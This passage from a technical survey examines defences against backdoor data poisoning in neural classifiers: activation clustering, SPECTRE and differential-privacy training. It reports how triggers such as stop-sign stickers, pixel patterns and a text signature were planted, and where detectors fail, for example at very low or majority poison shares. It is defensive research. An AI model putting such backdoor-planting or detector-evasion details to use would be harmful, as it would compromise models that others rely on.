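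For the traffic sign experiment, Chen and others cropped signs from LISA, a set of video frames filmed from a moving car, and sorted them into five classes. They used the familiar attack of adding a sticker to stop signs and labeling them "speed limit". Clustering separated the poisoned images from the clean ones perfectly when 15% or 33% of the target class was poisoned. At 10% or less, they could not plant a backdoor with this small dataset, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether the method detects sparse poison.

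The text experiment used movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. Chen and others copied positive reviews, added the signature "travelerthehorse", labeled them negative and mixed them in until they made up 10% of the negative class. Clustering again separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. The smaller cluster was easy to recognize as poisoned because its list of typical words contained the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are odd words for negative reviews. For images, averaging all the pictures in a cluster serves the same purpose as the word list.

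Chen and colleagues also tested whether 2-means could still separate out the poison when a class was naturally varied. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and they poisoned LISA's mixed class of warning signs with both stop signs and speed limit signs. The F1 score stayed above 99.6% in every test. As with the "pets" class in the spectral experiments, training did not require the network to separate 7s from 8s once they shared a label, so these tests provide little evidence about classes whose subgroups the network does keep apart.

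Once the defender knows which samples are poisoned and what their source class is, they can repair the existing network instead of retraining from scratch. Chen and colleagues relabeled the poisoned samples with their source class and continued training the network on those samples alone. This took 14 epochs (passes over the data), compared with 80 for a new network on the full dataset. On a test set of clean and triggered digits, the error rate for each class fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

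### Too little poison and too much

The objective of 2-means explains why small amounts of poison are hard to find. Suppose the clean samples form a bell-shaped cloud with standard deviation σ in its widest direction, and a share p of the class is poison at distance δ. Cutting the cloud in half lowers the average squared distance by about 0.64(1 − p)σ², while splitting off the poison lowers it by p(1 − p)δ². The algorithm prefers the second option only if

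δ > 0.8σ/√p.

The poison must therefore lie at least 2.5σ away when it makes up 10% of the class, and 8σ away when it makes up 1%. (Independent component analysis usually rescales the data, which changes the constant but not the trend.)

Measurements on MNIST show the same pattern. In *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023) stamped a 3 × 3 pixel trigger on relabeled digits and attacked each of the ten classes in turn. They used the size test and chose its threshold on trusted clean data, aiming for a 5% false positive rate.

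| Poison in the target class | AUROC | Recall at the chosen threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 56.3% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 62.8% | 9.9% |
| 9.6% | 75.7% | 39.5% |
| 13.4% | 95.8% | 79.2% |
| 18.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| 25.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 35.9% | 99.8% | 0% |
| 55.0% | 0.1% | 0% |

Recall at a 9.6% poisoning rate is far below what Chen and colleagues reported at 10%. The two groups used different networks, and Chen's team poisoned all ten classes at once, but neither paper explains the gap. Averages near 40% and 80% over ten target classes suggest that the split worked almost perfectly for some digits and failed completely for others.

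With 35.9% poison, clustering still separated poisoned from clean data almost perfectly, but the poisoned cluster was too large to count as suspicious. Above 50% poison, the clean cluster is the smaller one, so a defender who removes the smaller cluster discards the clean data. An attacker with enough access can exploit this by adding more poison. Raising the size limit does not solve the problem, because a clean class can also split 30 to 70 and would then be flagged.

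Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, ran into this limitation on CIFAR-10. Poisoning 10% of the whole dataset added 5,000 images to a target class that already had 5,000, so half of that class was poison. With a size limit of 35%, the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images in any of five runs, although the attack succeeded 97.2% of the time. The spectral score also failed in these runs, with an AUROC of 54.5%. Tamang doesn't explain why, but the result fits the score's known weakness when half a class is poison. Clustering doesn't depend on distance from the class mean, so it can still separate groups of similar size, as the 35.9% row shows, but identifying the poisoned group then requires something other than size.

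### False alarms on clean classes

Chen and colleagues based their thresholds on small networks and fairly simple data. With other networks and data, clean classes often look like two groups. Xiang and his co-authors trained six classifiers on clean CIFAR-10 data for each of four network designs and recorded the highest silhouette score of any class. The maximum was 0.52 for a wide ResNet, 0.29 for a compact ResNet, 0.23 for MobileNetV2 and 0.24 for DenseNet. All four exceed 0.15. With the wide ResNet, all six clean classifiers had a class that scored at least 0.35, so the recommended threshold would have produced a false alarm each time. Raising the threshold to 0.52 stopped the false alarms but missed more than half of the 18 attacks in the study.

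Xiang and colleagues also tested 2-means on poison that lies close to the clean samples. In one attack they added a faint chessboard pattern to 500 images and told the detector which class was the target. With the wide network, the suspicious cluster contained 88.4% of the poison and no clean images. With the compact network, it contained 30.6% of the poison and 45.0% of the clean images, and the attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time after removal and retraining. The spectral score also found less than a third of the poison with the compact network. They conclude that 2-means had divided the class along its natural subgroups. Such a mistake can remove close to half the class, because the defender discards a whole cluster.

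False alarms can also depend on chance. Tamang trained five networks on the same clean CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed. The detector flagged nothing in three runs, but in the other two it flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or 3.46% and 3.00% of the dataset. Tamang suspects that near-duplicates or visual subgroups within a class caused this, but did not confirm it. The clustering method also affects the false alarm rate. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) found that one variant wrongly flagged 61% of the samples in clean training data for code generators, while another flagged only 1%.

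A high silhouette score is weak evidence of an attack, even on large, widely used models. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, computed it for public ImageNet classifiers that nobody had deliberately poisoned. They compared sets of ordinary images with sets that also included images with "natural" triggers, patterns that fool a model although no attacker planted them. The scores overlapped, and many ordinary sets scored higher than sets with triggers. Natural triggers exploit features that the model learned from clean data, so this was a harder test than detecting planted poison, but the ordinary sets scored high without any trigger. A defender who relies on the silhouette score therefore needs to know how clean classes score on the same data and network, which usually requires trusted samples.

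## Robust covariance estimation: SPECTRE (Hayase and others, 2021)

An attacker can plant a working backdoor with too little poison for the spectral score to detect. Hayase and colleagues measured how much the spectral score misses on CIFAR-10. They added a one-pixel trigger to pictures of trucks, labeled them "deer", and then tried to remove the poison from the deer class. The table compares the spectral score with SPECTRE, the method they developed to detect these smaller amounts of poison.

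| Poisoned images | Attack success, no defense | Poison removed by spectral score | Attack success after | Poison removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0.0% |
| 250 | 89.0% | 103 | 88.0% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 83.4% | 122 | 0.0% |
| 62 | 33.1% | 0 | 51.9% | 59 | 0.0% |
| 31 | 7.5% | 0 | 2.3% | 30 | 0.0% |

With 125 poisoned images, filtering by the spectral score removed 188 images, all of them clean, and the attack then succeeded more often than before. Much of that increase may be chance, because the filtering raised the poisoned share of the class only from 2.4% to 2.5% and each success rate comes from a single training run.

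### Why the main direction misses the poison

Even without harmless groups, the top singular vector v can point away from the poison, because clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. Hayase and colleagues found that the poison often lies in directions where clean images vary little. Halving the number of poisoned images roughly halves the variance they add, which helps explain why the score fails so abruptly between 500 and 125 poisoned images.

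For example, suppose a class again holds eight genuine speed-limit signs and two stickered stop signs, but the genuine signs now vary widely in one direction, perhaps because of the lighting. Four of them lie at (±7, ±1) and four at (±1, ±1), while both stickered signs lie at (0, 4). The mean of all ten is (0, 0.8). The squared distances from it sum to 200 horizontally and 33.6 vertically, so the direction of greatest variance is v = (1, 0). Both stickered signs get a spectral score of 0, the lowest in the class, and a defender who removes the three highest-scoring images removes only genuine signs.

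Whitening solves this by rescaling the data so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. The genuine signs have a standard deviation of 5 horizontally and 1 vertically. Dividing the coordinates by these numbers moves the outer genuine signs to (±1.4, ±1) and the inner ones to (±0.2, ±1), and leaves the stickered signs at (0, 4). The sums of squares are now 8 horizontally and 33.6 vertically, so the main direction points at the poison.

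But the defender doesn't know which signs are genuine, and rescaling by the standard deviations of all ten doesn't work. The variances are 20 and 3.36, and after rescaling the class varies equally in every direction, so no main direction remains. Ranking by distance from the mean also fails, because two genuine signs have a squared distance of 3.41, while the stickered signs have 3.05.

### Estimating what clean data look like

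SPECTRE therefore estimates the mean and covariance of the clean samples by a method that a minority of poison can't shift much. The defender still trains a first network on all the data and retrains on what is left, and only the steps in between differ from the spectral method:

1. Record the representations of one class in the second-to-last residual block, where each image has 4,096 numbers.
2. Project them onto the k directions in which the class varies most.
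3. Compute a robust estimate of the clean mean μ̂ and the clean covariance Σ̂.
4. Whiten every sample: h̃ = Σ̂^(−1/2)(h − μ̂).
5. Compute a new kind of outlier score for every sample and remove the highest-scoring ones, again 1.5 times the assumed number of poisoned samples.

The estimator in step 3 comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when part of the data is corrupt. If clean data follow a Gaussian distribution, their covariance also determines how much any quadratic function of them, such as a squared projection, should vary. A group of poisoned samples can make one of these functions vary too much. The algorithm starts with the covariance of all the samples, finds the function with the largest excess variation, sets aside the samples with extreme values, and recomputes the covariance. It repeats this until no large excess remains. It uses differences between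 pairs of samples, so it can estimate the covariance before the mean. It then estimates the mean in a similar way, by looking for directions in which the whitened data still vary too much. The samples it sets aside still receive an outlier score in step 5.

For Gaussian data, a theorem guarantees an accurate estimate if the number of samples is at least on the order of d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the fraction of samples that are poisoned. With 4,096 dimensions and 5% poison, that is about 6.7 billion samples, which is why step 2 reduces the dimensions first. Even after reduction to k = 20 dimensions, it is 160,000, far more than the roughly 5,000 images in a class. These figures omit the theorem's constants and logarithmic factors, but they suggest that the guarantee does not cover the experiments.

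### The quantum entropy score

After whitening, a defender could rank samples by their distance from the clean mean or by their projection on the main direction. Hayase and colleagues use a score that lies between the two. They call it the quantum entropy (QUE) score, because its weights also solve an optimization problem that involves quantum entropy:

τ_i = h̃_iᵀ Q_α h̃_i / Tr(Q_α), with Q_α = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

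Here Σ̃ is the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over all whitened samples, ‖Σ̃‖ is its largest eigenvalue, I is the identity matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The score is a weighted average of a sample's squared coordinates along the principal directions of the whitened data. A direction with variance λ has weight exp(α(λ − 1)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

- At α = 0 all weights are equal, and the score is the squared distance from the clean mean divided by k.
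- As α goes to infinity, only the most variable direction counts, and the score becomes the squared projection on it.

Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout. This gives the most variable direction a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and a direction with variance 1 a weight of 1. If all the other directions have variance 1, the most variable one receives about three quarters of the total weight when k = 20 and a little over a third when k = 100.

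In the ten-sign example, Σ̃ has a variance of 0.8 horizontally and 4 vertically. The stickered signs score 8 at α = 0, 15.8 at α = 4 and 16 at α = ∞, and no genuine sign scores above 1.5. The choice of α can matter more on real data. In one test, each poisoned image carried one of three pixel triggers, and the test images carried all three. With only 62 poisoned images, the poison stood out in a single direction, and the many other directions diluted the distance measure (α = 0). Filtering with that measure left 22 poisoned images in the data, compared with 5 at α = 4.

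In another test, with a one-pixel trigger and 500 poisoned images, the poisoned data varied in many directions. The main direction of the whitened data was 35.7 degrees from the line between the clean and poisoned means. Filtering by projection onto the main direction left 118 poisoned images in the dataset, while filtering by the score with α = 4 left none.

### Choosing k and the target class

No single value of k works for every attack. If k is too small, the projection can lose the direction of the poison. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean data are far from Gaussian, and these distort the estimate. SPECTRE needed a k of at least 85 against an attack with two pixel triggers and 31 poisoned images, but at most about 55 against a clean-label attack with 500 poisoned images.

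The defender can't tell which k removes the most poison, so SPECTRE uses an indirect measure. For each k, it removes the suspected samples, computes the covariance of the rest, whitens the whole class with it and averages the QUE scores of all samples, including the removed ones. If the removed samples were the poison, they lie far out after whitening and raise the average. SPECTRE picks the k with the highest average. Across the tested attacks, choosing k this way removed 98.2% of the poison on average and 87.1% in the worst case. A fixed k of 20 removed 76.5% on average and none in the worst case, and a fixed k of 100 removed 86.8% on average and 4.0% in the worst case.

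SPECTRE identifies the target class by comparing the same average across classes. It identified the right class in every attack that succeeded more than 33% of the time. The defender then removes images only from that class, which on CIFAR-10 cuts the number removed to a tenth. However, the procedure always selects exactly one class, so it would select one even in a clean dataset, and if an attacker targets two classes, it leaves one of them unfiltered.

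### Striped images and clean-label poison

Hayase and colleagues also tested a periodic trigger, a faint pattern of stripes over the whole image. Even with 500 poisoned images, the spectral score removed only 19 of them, and the attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time. SPECTRE removed 493 and reduced attack success to 0.4%. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time without a defense, 96.8% after the spectral score and 0.1% after SPECTRE.

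For the clean-label tests, Hayase and others made deer images harder to recognize, either by adding a small perturbation that misleads a classifier or by using a generative network to blend them with another class. They also put a small black-and-white patch in each corner. A network trained on such images tends to rely on the patches. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

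| Alteration | Poisoned images | Attack success, no defense | Spectral score | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 250 | 93.2% | 250 | 140 | 250 |
| Perturbation | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |
| Perturbation | 62 | 85.6% | 0 | 5 | 62 |
| Blend | 250 | 58.4% | 47 | 78 | 250 |
| Blend | 125 | 68.0% | 28 | 20 | 125 |
| Blend | 62 | 26.1% | 0 | 2 | 62 |

The comparison with activation clustering is not entirely fair. Hayase and colleagues helped that method by identifying the cluster with the larger share of poison. But they removed only 1.5 times as many images as were poisoned, drawn at random from that cluster, and repeated the clustering as they went, whereas the original method removes the whole cluster.

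To find out which steps matter, they also ran SPECTRE without whitening and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of all samples. These are the numbers of poisoned images removed:

| Attack | Poisoned images | No whitening | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 250 | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
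| Two periodic patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Clean-label perturbation | 125 | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label blend | 125 | 79 | 124 | 125 |

For the pixel attack with 125 images, the paper gives 124 here and 122 in its main results. Ordinary whitening was enough for the clean-label attacks at this size, but the pixel and periodic attacks needed the robust estimate.

### The conflict with the 2018 experiments

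The spectral score's failure at 250 images contradicts the original results. In all 18 ResNet experiments that Tran and colleagues ran with 250 poisoned images, the backdoor disappeared after retraining. Hayase and colleagues say they reproduced this set-up, but the two set-ups differ in several ways.

| | 2018 experiments | 2021 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Second-to-last residual unit | Second-to-last residual block, 4,096 numbers |
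| Trigger | Pixel, X or L, with varying position and color | One pixel with fixed position and color |
| Class pair | Eight pairs, without truck to deer | Truck to deer; nine other pairs, but only with 125 and 500 images |
| Poison left out of 250 | 0 to 57 | 147 |

Both teams probably used the same layer, where a ResNet of this design outputs 64 channels of 8 × 8 values, or 4,096 in total. They may have processed that output differently, since the 2018 paper doesn't give the length of its vectors. The trigger is also an unlikely explanation, because Hayase and colleagues took their pixel from the 2018 experiments. Their attack wasn't unusually weak either. It succeeded 89.0% of the time, and in the four 2018 runs with success rates between 87% and 90%, only 1 to 14 poisoned images remained.

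The class pair clearly matters. In the nine additional pairs, with one pixel and 500 poisoned images, the spectral score removed between 195 and 491 of the poisoned images, and attack success fell below 5% for only three pairs. The results agree for ship to frog, the one pair that appears in both papers: the score removed 491 of 500 poisoned images in 2021, and 497 and 500 in the two runs of 2018. But the class pair can hardly explain all of the difference between the papers, since the method succeeded on all eight pairs in 2018.

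Another possible cause of the conflict is a difference in how the score is computed. Tran and colleagues subtract the class mean from each representation before projecting it on v. The pseudocode for the same defense in the 2021 paper uses the centered data to find v but then ranks the uncentered representations. In the worked example from the section on spectral signatures, ranking uncentered representations would put genuine signs in the top three places. The 2021 text describes the method as removing points far from the mean, so the difference may be only a slip in notation. Running both versions of the score on the same poisoned datasets would show whether it matters.

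### A guarantee under Gaussian assumptions

The 2021 paper gives no proof that SPECTRE removes poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supply one for a simplified version. Two of them, Hayase and Oh, also worked on SPECTRE. They assume that the clean and the poisoned representations each follow a Gaussian distribution, and that after whitening by the clean covariance the poison has a variance of at most ξ < 1 in every direction. Let ρ be the distance between the two means after this whitening. If

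ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

for a large enough constant c, and ε is small enough, then with probability 9/10 the filter reduces the share of poison from ε to the order of ε³. A larger constant gives any higher power.

The proof first shows that, after robust whitening, the main direction of the data is nearly parallel to the line between the two means. It then bounds how many poisoned samples can fall below the threshold. It covers only the version of the score with infinite α.

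This condition is much weaker than the one in Lemma 3.1 for the spectral score. That lemma measures distance against the largest standard deviation in any direction and requires the distance to grow with 1/√ε. Going from 5% to 0.5% poison multiplies the required distance by 3.2, but multiplies √log(1/ε) by only 1.3. Wang and colleagues measure distance against the clean data's spread in the poison's own direction, so poison counts as far away if it lies in a direction where the clean data vary little.

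Hayase and others also argue that both whitening and robustness are necessary, using a construction like the ten-sign example above. All the poison lies in a direction in which clean data barely vary. Without whitening, the filter removes clean samples, which raises the share of poison. Ordinary, non-robust whitening makes the variance equal in every direction, so in high dimensions the direction the filter picks is unlikely to point toward the poison.

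This guarantee requires an even larger sample, on the order of d²/ε³. In their federated-learning experiments, Wang and colleagues used 50 participants (clients) per round. As a baseline, they ran SPECTRE alone, estimating a 32-dimensional covariance from 50 vectors, one average representation per client.

That baseline failed under long training because a few malicious clients got past the filter each round, and the model slowly learned the backdoor from them. With 15% malicious clients, the attack on CIFAR-10 eventually succeeded 75.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second model, which they trained only on the filtered updates and stopped training before it could learn the backdoor. Whenever the main model predicts the target class, the second model makes the final decision. This reduced attack success to 1.4%.

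### Where SPECTRE fails

The abstract of the published version says that SPECTRE completely removes backdoors "whenever the benchmark backdoor attacks are successful", but the appendix reports exceptions. In the nine additional class pairs, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison when the attack used one pixel, but it sometimes failed when the attack used three. With 125 three-pixel images of deer labeled "automobile", it removed none, and with 125 of dogs labeled "cat", it removed one. With 500 of airplanes labeled "truck", it removed 374, and the attack still succeeded 57.6% of the time. Hayase and colleagues suspect that in these cases the network merges clean and poisoned representations before the layer they inspected.

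Like the spectral score, SPECTRE requires a guess at the amount of poison. Hayase and colleagues found that guessing too high made little difference to how much poison they caught.

SPECTRE also missed many poisoned images in independent tests. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, gave it the true target class and the exact number of poisoned images. Its average recall was 86.0% over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, but only 65.6% on CIFAR-100 and 66.1% on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The reported error rates imply that they removed exactly as many images as were poisoned, instead of the usual 50% more, which may have lowered recall somewhat.

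Most of the drop probably has a different cause. A robust estimator describes the majority of the data, and in many of these tests the poison was the majority of the target class, because Tiny ImageNet, like CIFAR-100, has only 500 clean images per class. In two attacks on Tiny ImageNet, 1,000 poisoned images joined about 500 clean ones, and SPECTRE's recall was 50.8%. SPECTRE had separated the two groups almost perfectly but removed the wrong one first, so the 1,000 images it removed included 492 clean ones, nearly all the clean images in the class.

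Higher recall can be misleading here too. In three attacks on CIFAR-100, 2,500 poisoned images were mixed with 500 clean ones, and recall was 82% to 83%. That is no better than picking 2,500 of those 3,000 images at random, which would give 83% on average.

SPECTRE did much better where poison was a clear minority. In the eight CIFAR-10 attacks that poisoned at most 2% of the dataset, its recall was between 83% and 100%, even though one of the attacks was designed to keep the poisoned representations close to the clean ones.

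But SPECTRE can fail even when the share of poison is small. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested four newer clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which poisoned 10% of the target class. SPECTRE reduced the success rate of Narcissus, which optimizes its trigger, from 91% to 12%. The other three attacks use fixed triggers on carefully chosen images of the target class. SPECTRE reduced the success rate of one from 94% to 56% and of another from 94% to 76%, but the attack with the simplest trigger, a patch, stayed at 90%. In the 2021 experiments, SPECTRE had removed every poisoned image from clean-label attacks of the same size. Both 2026 papers propose competing detectors, so the researchers had less reason to tune SPECTRE carefully.

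## Training with differential privacy (Du, Jia and Song, 2020)

Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE all let a first network learn the backdoor and then search its representations for traces. Du and colleagues instead use differential privacy to train a network that can learn little from a few unusual samples, and flag the samples with the highest loss. Computer scientists originally developed differential privacy to publish statistics about people without revealing whose records are in the data.

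### What differential privacy guarantees

A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole training procedure and its output is the trained network. Let S be the set of networks that classify a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign, and suppose that training without a certain image produces such a network 1% of the time. With ε = 0.1, adding the image can raise this to at most 1.1%, plus δ, which is usually tiny. With ε = 1 the limit is 2.7%, and with ε = 5 it is 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

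This ε is a privacy parameter that the defender chooses, whereas the papers on spectral signatures and SPECTRE use ε for the share of poison in a class.

The guarantee covers one record, but an attacker adds many. Applying the inequality k times gives a factor of e^(kε) for k records. With ε = 0.1, 50 poisoned images raise the factor to 148, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

### One training step with numbers

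In ordinary training, the computer takes a small batch of samples and calculates a gradient for each, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise that sample's loss fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. DP-SGD adds two operations. It shortens every gradient longer than a bound C to length C (clipping), and it adds Gaussian noise to the sum. For a batch of B samples with gradients g_i, the result is

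g = (1/B) · (Σ g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C) + noise), with noise of standard deviation σC in each coordinate.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and a batch contains three clean signs and one stickered stop sign.

| Sample | Gradient | Length | After clipping at C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| Clean 2 | (0.6, 0.0) | 0.60 | (0.6, 0.0) |
| Clean 3 | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.72 | (0.6, −0.4) |
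| Stickered | (−6.0, 8.0) | 10.00 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Sum | (−4.5, 8.0) | | (0.9, 0.8) |

The clean gradients alone add up to (1.5, 0). Without clipping, the stickered sign's gradient makes the first coordinate negative, so the step undoes what the network would have learned from the clean signs, but with clipping the first coordinate stays positive. If σ = 0.1, the noise might be (0.05, −0.10), which makes the sum (0.95, 0.70). Dividing by four and multiplying by a learning rate of 0.15 gives (0.036, 0.026), which the computer subtracts from the weights.

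Clipping limits the size of each sample's gradient, but several poisoned samples can still have a large combined effect. With two such stickered signs in the batch, the clipped sum would be (0.3, 1.6), and the poison would again dominate the step. Poisoned samples that share a trigger and a label tend to have similar gradients, which add up over many steps, while the random noise tends to cancel out.

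The stickered sign's gradient is long because the network gets that sign badly wrong, so it shrinks as the network learns the trigger. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) measured this change on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The researchers put a white square on 1% of the images, labeled those "coat" and continued training a small network. The poisoned gradients were much larger than the clean ones in the early epochs, but the difference shrank as the network learned the square, so clipping has to work from the start.

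### What Theorem 2 states

Theorem 2 uses the definition of an outlier given earlier, with its threshold T. Du and colleagues scale losses to lie between 0 and 1. Let h be a network that a differentially private algorithm trains on n clean samples and c outliers. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, every outlier z̃ satisfies

E[l(h, z̃)] − E[l(h, z)] ≥ T − 2 · ( ξ(n, ε, δ) + √(n(e^ε − 1 + δ)²/2 · log(2/γ)) + e^(cε) − 1 + c·e^(cε)·δ ).

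The left side is the gap between the network's loss on the outlier and its average loss on clean data. The larger it is, the easier the outlier is to find. The terms on the right have these meanings:

- T is the gap that an ideal model would show.
- ξ measures how far private training on n clean samples falls short of the ideal model. It shrinks with more data and grows with more noise.
- The square root allows for an untypical draw of the n clean samples.
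- The terms with c bound the influence of the outliers. They come from extending the privacy guarantee from one record to c records.

A large ε lets the outliers influence the network, while a small ε requires so much noise that the network learns little. Du and colleagues conclude that the best value lies in between, and that ε should be smaller when there are more outliers. The theorem also assumes that ξ exists, which nobody can prove for neural networks. Du and colleagues tested this assumption by training private models on random subsets of MNIST. As the subsets and ε grew, the losses came closer to those of a model trained on all the data.

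### The values of ε that the theorem requires

Du and colleagues do not put numbers into the bound, but a short calculation shows that it covers little. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so T is at most 1, and the right side can be positive only if e^(cε) − 1 is less than one half. This requires cε to be below about 0.4. With 600 poisoned images, or 1% of MNIST, ε must be below 0.0007. Including the square root, with γ = 5%, lowers this limit to about 0.0005, even if ξ is zero.

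Training at such values is unrealistic. The standard formula that Du and colleagues quote is σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε for C = 1, which gives a σ of about 6,900 for a single noisy sum at ε = 0.0007 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Drawing random batches reduces the noise needed, but repeating the step 18,000 times, as in their experiments, increases it again. Their backdoor experiments used a σ of at most 0.5, and one of the best settings used no noise, so it had no finite ε. The theorem correctly implies that more poison makes detection harder, but it can't explain why the method worked in these experiments.

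### The backdoor test on MNIST

For the backdoor test, Du and colleagues used the same kind of attack as in the MNIST test of activation clustering, with four inverted pixels as the trigger and the next digit as the label. They poisoned 0.5%, 1% or 5% of the whole dataset, trained a small convolutional network and ranked the training images by loss. The table gives results, as percentages, for ordinary training, clipping alone with C = 1, and the noise level with the highest AUPR.

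| Poison | Training | AUPR | AUROC | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Ordinary | 73.0 | 99.26 | 47.85 | 98.93 |
| 0.5% | Clipping only | 91.2 | 99.92 | 0.23 | 97.66 |
| 0.5% | Clipping, σ = 0.005 | 92.6 | 99.90 | 0.17 | 97.57 |
| 1% | Ordinary | 27.0 | 95.23 | 97.12 | 98.95 |
| 1% | Clipping only | 92.1 | 99.88 | 0.35 | 97.84 |
| 1% | Clipping, σ = 0.05 | 95.1 | 99.94 | 0.37 | 97.80 |
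| 5% | Ordinary | 14.9 | 78.88 | 98.10 | 99.11 |
| 5% | Clipping only | 95.3 | 99.79 | 0.30 | 97.46 |
| 5% | Clipping, σ = 0.1 | 95.3 | 99.82 | 0.39 | 97.34 |

Most of the improvement came from clipping. At a 1% poisoning rate, clipping raised the AUPR by 65 points, and the best noise level added another 3. At 5%, noise added nothing. Du and colleagues present these results as a benefit of differential privacy, but clipping without noise provides no privacy guarantee. They don't report repeated runs, so differences of a few points between noise levels may be due to chance.

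The results at 1% also show that a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. At an AUROC of 95.23%, an average of about 2,800 of the 59,400 clean images rank above each poisoned image, and there are only 600 poisoned images. Clipping raises the AUROC by less than 5 points, to 99.88%, but reduces that average to about 70.

Du and colleagues also fixed the noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the clipping bound from 0.5 to 3. At 1% poison the AUPR stayed between 88.1% and 93.5%, and the attack's success rate never exceeded 0.5% at any poisoning rate. The method therefore did not need a finely tuned bound, at least on this dataset.

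However, the attack may have been unusually easy to suppress. The label depends on both the trigger and the digit, so the network must learn ten separate rules, and at 1% poison it sees only about 60 examples of each. If the trigger always led to the same label, the network would have all 600 examples to learn a single rule from. Du and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept.

### Letters among digits and errors in server logs

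Noise mattered more in their experiments with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs common kinds of images well, so a large reconstruction error marks an unusual one. Du and colleagues mixed pictures of the letters A to J into the MNIST digits and tried to detect the letters by their reconstruction error. The table shows the AUPR.

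| Share of letters | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Best noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% (σ = 0.01 to 1) |
| 0.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% (σ = 5) |
| 5% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 96.8% (σ = 5) |
| 10% | 72.2% | 77.8% | 97.1% (σ = 10) |

Clipping was enough when there were few letters, but when there were many, clipping alone helped little or not at all, and the best results needed strong noise. This matches the direction of the theorem. In practice, however, the defender doesn't know the share of outliers, so can't tell which noise level is best. At σ = 10, the AUPR for 0.1% letters fell to 90.2%, below that of ordinary training. At σ = 50, the autoencoders no longer learned the digits properly, and the AUPR was between 66% and 88%. Du and colleagues advise starting with a little noise and increasing it only as long as the model still converges.

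Du, Jia and Song also tested the idea on real server logs, collected over 48 hours from 203 machines running Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. Experts had labeled each of some 575,000 sessions as normal or abnormal. An existing detector, DeepLog, trains a network to predict the next log message and raises an alarm if the actual message is not among the k most likely ones. Without DP-SGD, DeepLog missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. With DP-SGD, σ = 0.25 and k = 15, it missed 123 and raised 1,040 false alarms. With σ = 1 and k = 18, it missed 383 and raised 762 false alarms, both fewer than without DP-SGD.

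Whether the first setting is better depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. Du and colleagues argue that an administrator can check a false alarm, while a missed fault may go unnoticed until it causes a disaster. The experiment has little to do with poisoning, though, because DeepLog's training set contained only sessions that the experts had labeled normal, with no known outliers. DP-SGD presumably helped by keeping the network from overfitting to rare but normal sequences.

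### Running time and lost accuracy

DP-SGD is slow because it needs a separate gradient for every sample, whereas ordinary training needs only the average over the batch. Du and colleagues report that an epoch could take up to 80 times as long. The slowdown varies with the model and the software. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), training text classifiers took only about 2.2 times as long.

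Clean accuracy on MNIST fell by only 1 to 2 points. A defender can avoid even this drop by using the private network only to find poison, then training an ordinary network on the cleaned data. But the method can also flag harmless examples from rare groups. Du and colleagues note that it exploits an effect Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had reported earlier in 2019, that private training reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for others. A rare but genuine type of road sign can therefore receive a high loss for the same reason as a poisoned sign with a sticker on it.

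### Whether privacy itself protects

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, tried to separate the effect of privacy from that of clipping. They trained logistic regressions to tell 3s from 5s with a private method that adds a random term to the loss function instead of clipping. To attack a chosen test image, they put five mislabeled copies of it into the training set. They measured vulnerability on a scale where 0 means the defense cancels the attack and 1 means the model is as vulnerable as an undefended one.

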